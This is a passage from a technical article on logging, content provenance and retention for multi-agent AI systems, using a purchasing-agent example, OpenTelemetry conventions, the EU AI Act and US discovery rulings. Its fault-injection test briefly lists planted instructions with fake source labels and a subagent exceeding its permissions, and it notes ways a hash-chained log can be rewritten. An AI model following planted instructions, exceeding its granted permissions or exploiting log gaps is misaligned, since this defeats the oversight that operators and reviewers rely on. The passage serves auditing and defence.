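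The message also can't show what happened after the coordinator sent it. The purchasing agent may have opened a different version of the shortlist, or compaction may have removed the exclusions from its context before it placed the order. Some of the coordinator's statements could also be wrong, such as its claim that the basket was empty. To check any of this, the reviewer needs records from the harness, the artifact store and the shop's server.

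## Logging and keeping the material that messages refer to

The rewritten purchasing message cites version 2 of shortlist.csv, but the coordinator can't guarantee that version 2 will still exist in six months or prove which version the purchasing agent opened. A reviewer can find out what the agent read only if the system logged the version when the agent opened it and someone kept that version's content.

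The harness should write the record, because a model's account of what it read may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write a record each time content moves and keep it in a store that the agents can't modify.

### One record for each movement

They list eight kinds of movement, which they call transfers. An observation brings a tool result or web page into the working context, and context assembly loads instructions, tool descriptions and recalled memories. The other six are compaction, memory writes, merges of saved memories, actions, rollbacks to an earlier state, and delegation to a subagent.

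All eight use the same format. For the order from Borel, the record of the purchasing agent's 10:09 read might look like this.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Place in the log | Observation, step 14, 10:09, with the hash of the previous record |
| Who acted, and with what permission | The purchasing agent, on behalf of the office manager, with read access to shared memory |
| What went in | Version 4 of supply-exclusions, its content hash, and a source label |
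| What came out | The passage added to the context, its ID and hash, and a pointer to the full text |
| Checks | The passage matches the store's copy |
| Snapshots | Empty here, since only actions and rollbacks use this part |

The IDs and hashes let a reviewer trace content from one record to the next. The record of the order lists the passages in the model's input, including the exclusions. The record for the exclusions passage gives its version as 4, and the record of the write that created version 4 identifies the agent that removed Borel and lists the passages that agent had drawn on. This trail, called the content's lineage, shows which passages the purchasing agent had when it placed the order, but not which of them influenced the order.

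Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an edit to record 14 leaves record 15 with a hash that no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole store can recalculate every later hash, and if they delete only the last few records, the rest still form a valid chain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. A simpler precaution is to send the latest hash to another department every evening, so that nobody can rewrite the earlier records unnoticed.

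### When one missing field makes a question unanswerable

A log can show that an action happened but lack the detail needed to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned.

They also prove that if a rule that software can check depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant records has that field, then the log can't show whether the agent complied. Suppose the office's rule is "Buy nothing from a supplier excluded by the version of the list you read." Checking it requires the version number, so a log without version numbers can't settle the matter, however many events it contains.

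Missing events can also mislead a reviewer. In the review of the refurbished toner, the trace contained no memory search, so the reviewer concluded that the purchasing agent hadn't looked up the exclusions. That conclusion is safe only if the harness would have logged a search. Nian and colleagues note that a reviewer can't always distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that wasn't logged, and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. If the harness had written "memory recall started, 0 entries added, recall finished", the reviewer would have had positive evidence that the exclusions never reached the agent.

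### A test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version of their record-keeping layer and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs had no faults. The other 120 had injected faults from six families, with 20 runs in each:

- planted instructions with a fake source label
- user constraints lost in compaction
- limits on a claim's use lost when memories merged
- a single approval used again after a rollback
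- a rollback that left old state on the model's server
- a subagent that exceeded the permissions or trust labels it had received

The task was to trace each fault back through the records to the step where it began. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs with the right step found |
|---|---|
| Standard telemetry on model and tool operations | 13 of 120 (10.8%) |
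| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Full transfer records | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |
| Transfer records without lineage | 58 of 120 (48.3%) |
| Transfer records without approvals and snapshots | 78 of 120 (65.0%) |
| Transfer records without comparisons from before and after a rewrite | 100 of 120 (83.3%) |

These results are much less impressive than they look, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the records to catch faults of those kinds. The last three rows make this visible. Removing lineage lost 60 runs, removing approvals and snapshots lost 40, and removing the comparisons lost 18:

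60 + 40 + 18 = 118

That is exactly the number of runs solved with the full records. Most likely, each family of faults depended on one group of fields, so faults in that family couldn't be solved once the group was removed. The standard logs were also unlikely to help much, because most of the faults occurred in transfers that they don't cover.

Unplanned failures are harder to trace. Even with full traces, Chen and colleagues' best method found the right step in only a third of cases from the TraceElephant runs. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their records still need testing on live workloads.

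The test is good evidence for the narrower claim that matters for references. A log of tool calls won't show where a memory lost its source in a merge or where a constraint disappeared in compaction. To show that, some record has to identify the content before and after the change.

### Small records and large content

The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte. Seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write. Model-based checks take far longer because each requires another model call.

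The records are small because the content is somewhere else. Each one has a pointer to a backing store, which keeps the full text, and a hash for checking it. The size of the backing store depends heavily on how the harness saves model inputs. In the earlier example, four agents each sent the table of 340 offers to the model on 15 turns, which makes 60 inputs. At four characters per token, the 20,000-token table takes up about 80 kilobytes. If the harness saves every input whole, the copies of the table alone come to

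60 × 80 = 4,800 kilobytes

If it saves the table once, under its hash, and writes a 524-byte record for each use, the total is

80 + 60 × 0.524 ≈ 111 kilobytes

or about a fortieth as much. For this to work, the harness has to divide each input into passages and hash them separately. The hash of a whole input changes on every turn, so two inputs that both contain the table would look like unrelated files.

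Screenshots are the main exception. An agent that shops through a browser acts on images of pages, and nobody can fetch the same page again once its prices change. Archiving the screens from a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes or more. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions, or only the differences between one screen and the next. But cropping can remove details a reviewer needs, such as a $9 delivery charge at the bottom of the page when the harness keeps only the region around the "Buy" button.

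### OpenTelemetry and content stored elsewhere

Most developers will use an existing record format. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for traces so that software from different companies can read them. A trace is made up of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

By default, these spans leave out most of what a reviewer needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A default trace of the purchasing order could show that the agent called the checkout tool and when it did so, but not which basket it paid for.

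Developers who want to keep the content can put it on the spans, which suits testing environments, or store it elsewhere and put references on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage in production where volume or sensitive data is a concern, partly because it allows separate access controls for the content.

The trace then has its own outside references, and the conventions didn't define how to write them. The April 2026 text contains the line "TODO: document a common approach to record references to externally stored content." Until one exists, each developer can invent field names, so a script that collects references from one system may find none in another.

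*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post from a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026. On August 21, the repository was still labeled as in development and had no official release. The conventions there also cover memory operations, so a memory search can have its own span. Anyone who relies on the field names should record which version of the conventions the log follows.

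Even a span for a search may omit which version of a document the search returned. For retrieved documents, the April text lists an identifier and a relevance score as the minimum. In the order from Borel, those two values would show that the purchasing agent found the exclusions entry, but not whether it read version 3 or version 4, so a developer would have to add the version number.

### A working example from Google Cloud

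Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* describes a way to log prompts and responses from agents built with ADK or LangGraph. The software saves each one as a file in a storage bucket, then writes a log entry with labels such as `gen_ai.input.messages_ref`, whose value is the file's address. A reviewer can open the trace in Google's viewer, which fetches the files and displays them as a conversation.

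This covers much of what a reviewer needs, because the stored prompt is the logged model input that many questions depend on. But the labels in Google's example contain no content hash. The harness could add one so that a reviewer can check that nobody has replaced the file.

A stored prompt can contain further references. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the documentation for its Python tools, lists two message parts that represent a file by its ID or address instead of its content. If the purchasing agent's harness passed the shortlist to the model in one of these ways, the bucket would contain the prompt but not the shortlist. The harness has to save such files separately.

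The same Python tools can lose content during busy periods. By default, the queue holds at most 20 uploads, and the software drops new ones when it is full. If an upload raises an error, the software logs it and lets the agent continue. This is sensible for a service that has to keep running, but gaps are most likely when many agents are working at once. An operator can find gaps by comparing the number of model calls with the number of stored inputs each day. Before making a call that can't be undone, such as a payment, the harness could wait until the content is stored.

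To save money, many operators keep only a sample of their traces, for example one in ten. OpenTelemetry advises uploading content whether or not its trace is in the sample, so the bucket may hold content from the other nine runs without a span to show which run it came from. Google's separate log entries help with this, provided the operator doesn't sample those too.

### How long the material lasts

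Content that the harness doesn't copy lasts only as long as whoever stores it chooses to keep it. The table compares some typical periods.

| Material | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Conversation memory in a MuleSoft broker | 24 hours by default |
| A basket in Alexander's example | 24 hours after its last use |
| A deleted memory on Google's service | Recoverable for 48 hours |
| A response stored by OpenAI | 30 days by default |
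| An Anthropic code container | 30 days after its creation |
| Anthropic's copy of API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Log entries in Google Cloud | 30 days by default |
| Files uploaded through Anthropic's Files API | Until the customer deletes them |
| Logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | At least six months |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the storage periods for API data and uploaded files. Its exceptions include longer storage for legal reasons or to enforce Anthropic's usage policy.

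The container's 30-day limit, unlike the basket's 24-hour limit, doesn't restart each time an agent uses the container. If a message cites a file in the container on day 25, the reference works for five more days.

The container's logged expiry time can also mislead a reviewer. The `expires_at` value that Anthropic returns with each container is a moving limit, shorter than the 30-day limit. Anthropic saves an idle container's state after about five minutes, so a reviewer who finds an `expires_at` value from two weeks ago should still try to reopen the container.

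### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and organizations that use them, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that buys toner would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

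These duties haven't started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

For most systems, the Act requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, without listing the exact fields. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, an organization could arguably keep its logs for the required six months while the files they cite expire. With a 30-day referent, that leaves

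183 − 30 = 153 days

or about five months in which a reviewer can read the reference but can't follow it.

### Matching the lifetimes

A log's reference to other material works only until either the log or the material disappears. Google Cloud therefore advises developers to give the bucket that stores prompts the same retention period as the log that points to it. Matching the periods is enough when the software creates the log entry and the file together, as it does in Google Cloud's setup.

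An office should keep a file or other material that a message refers to until the last log entry citing it expires. Suppose the office keeps its logs for six months, and its research agent saved version 2 of a shortlist on November 3. If the office counts six months from that date, it will delete the file on May 3. But if the coordinator cites version 2 again on January 15, that message will stay in the log until July 15, and for the last ten weeks it will refer to a deleted file.

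If another party controls when content expires, the harness has to copy it before then. It can download a file from a container when a message first cites the file. It can also read a basket just before checkout and save the server's reply, which is safer than relying on the shop to keep an empty basket after the order goes through.

### Deleting private content without breaking the log

Copies made for reviewers contain whatever the agents handled, which may include customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. An office may have to delete some of this data before its logs expire, and may not want everyone who reads the logs to see it.

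Keeping the text out of the log makes deletion much easier. If the log contained a customer's address, removing it would change that record's hash and break the chain. When the log holds only a pointer and a hash, the office can delete the address from the backing store and leave the chain intact. It should log the deletion with the date and the reason, so that a reviewer who later finds nothing at the pointer can record the referent as deleted instead of wondering whether it ever existed.

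The hash that remains can still give something away. A plain hash protects a long document well, but it doesn't protect short content that someone can guess. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which mix a secret key into the calculation:

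keyed hash = HMAC(key, content)

HMAC is a standard method for combining the two. Only someone with the key can test a guess.

The same weakness can help a reviewer. Suppose the office has lost the old versions of the exclusions, but the log has a plain hash of what the purchasing agent read. The reviewer can hash "Exclude Acme" and "Exclude Acme and Borel" and see which one matches, provided the wording is exact. With a keyed hash, the reviewer needs the key, or someone who holds it and will run the comparison. Whoever manages the keys should keep them as long as the log is kept.

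An office can also use a separate key for each customer's data and destroy that key when the customer asks for deletion. Without the key, nobody can test guesses about the data against the hashes that remain in the log. A reviewer could still show that the agent read one of that customer's records at 10:09, but could no longer check what the record contained.

A hash can't replace a screenshot, because a reviewer has to look at the image. Shah and Kathrotia recommend redacting personal data from screenshots before archiving them.

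In Google Cloud's setup, a reviewer who can read the log but not the bucket gets a permission error for every prompt. The office should decide in advance who can grant access to the content, because the people who run the agents may be the ones under review.

### Material that another organization holds

Some copies are outside the office's control. Companies can arrange "zero data retention" with Anthropic, under which it doesn't ordinarily store their API inputs and outputs. But Anthropic says that files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them, and its *API and data retention* lists code execution among the features that the arrangement doesn't cover. A privacy officer might assume that nothing is left at Anthropic when a customer file is still there, and a reviewer might make the same assumption and never ask for the file.

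Who holds the data can also depend on how the office reaches the model. Some Claude models require customers to allow data retention. Anthropic keeps the data if they use its own API, but the data stays with Amazon if they use Amazon Bedrock, and with Google if they use Google Cloud's agent platform. A reviewer therefore can't tell whom to ask from the model's name alone. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the server's address, which would usually show who holds the data.

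The office's harness can't write records for a shop's server, or for a remote agent that keeps its memory and tools private, but it can save everything they send back. A signed order confirmation with the items, the account and the basket's ID would be especially useful, because a reviewer could verify it even after the shop had deleted the basket. A contract between the office and the other company can set how long each side keeps its records and who may ask for them.

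A remote agent's reply could also include a hash of the file the agent relied on. The hash would reveal almost nothing about a long file, but if a dispute later forced the company to hand over the file, the office could use the hash to check that it was the same one. For a short file, the company would need to add a random value before hashing and disclose that value along with the file.

### Linked documents in US courts

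American courts have dealt with a similar problem in ordinary email. Before a trial, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. If an email links to a document in cloud storage instead of attaching it, people may edit the document for months after the email is sent, so the two sides can end up arguing about which version counts.

In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a federal magistrate judge in New York ruled that linked Google Drive files don't always count as attachments, because a linked document might not be a necessary part of the message. She didn't make Noom collect its email again with software that could match links to files, but she let the plaintiffs ask for particular linked documents when they couldn't tell which file a link pointed to.

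The parties in the StubHub refund litigation had agreed to produce linked documents as if they were attachments, and in 2023 a California court held StubHub to the agreement. A year later the same judge relaxed the requirement, after StubHub showed that it was often impossible to meet.

In 2024, the court handling the litigation over sexual assaults of Uber passengers ordered Uber to produce the version of each linked document that was probably in place when the message was sent, where Uber's tools made this feasible. The tools couldn't do this automatically for email that Uber had already archived, so the court let the plaintiffs choose up to 200 links for Uber to trace by hand. In the insulin pricing litigation the same year, a New Jersey judge declined to require such versions for all linked documents because of the burden, but left room for specific requests.

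These are trial court rulings on particular facts. They don't bind other courts, and none concerned AI agents. But in each case, much of the argument was about the cost of working out, years later, which document a link had led to. A harness can log the version of each linked document when the message is sent. At 524 bytes per record, logging 200 links would take about 100 kilobytes, plus the space to keep the documents.
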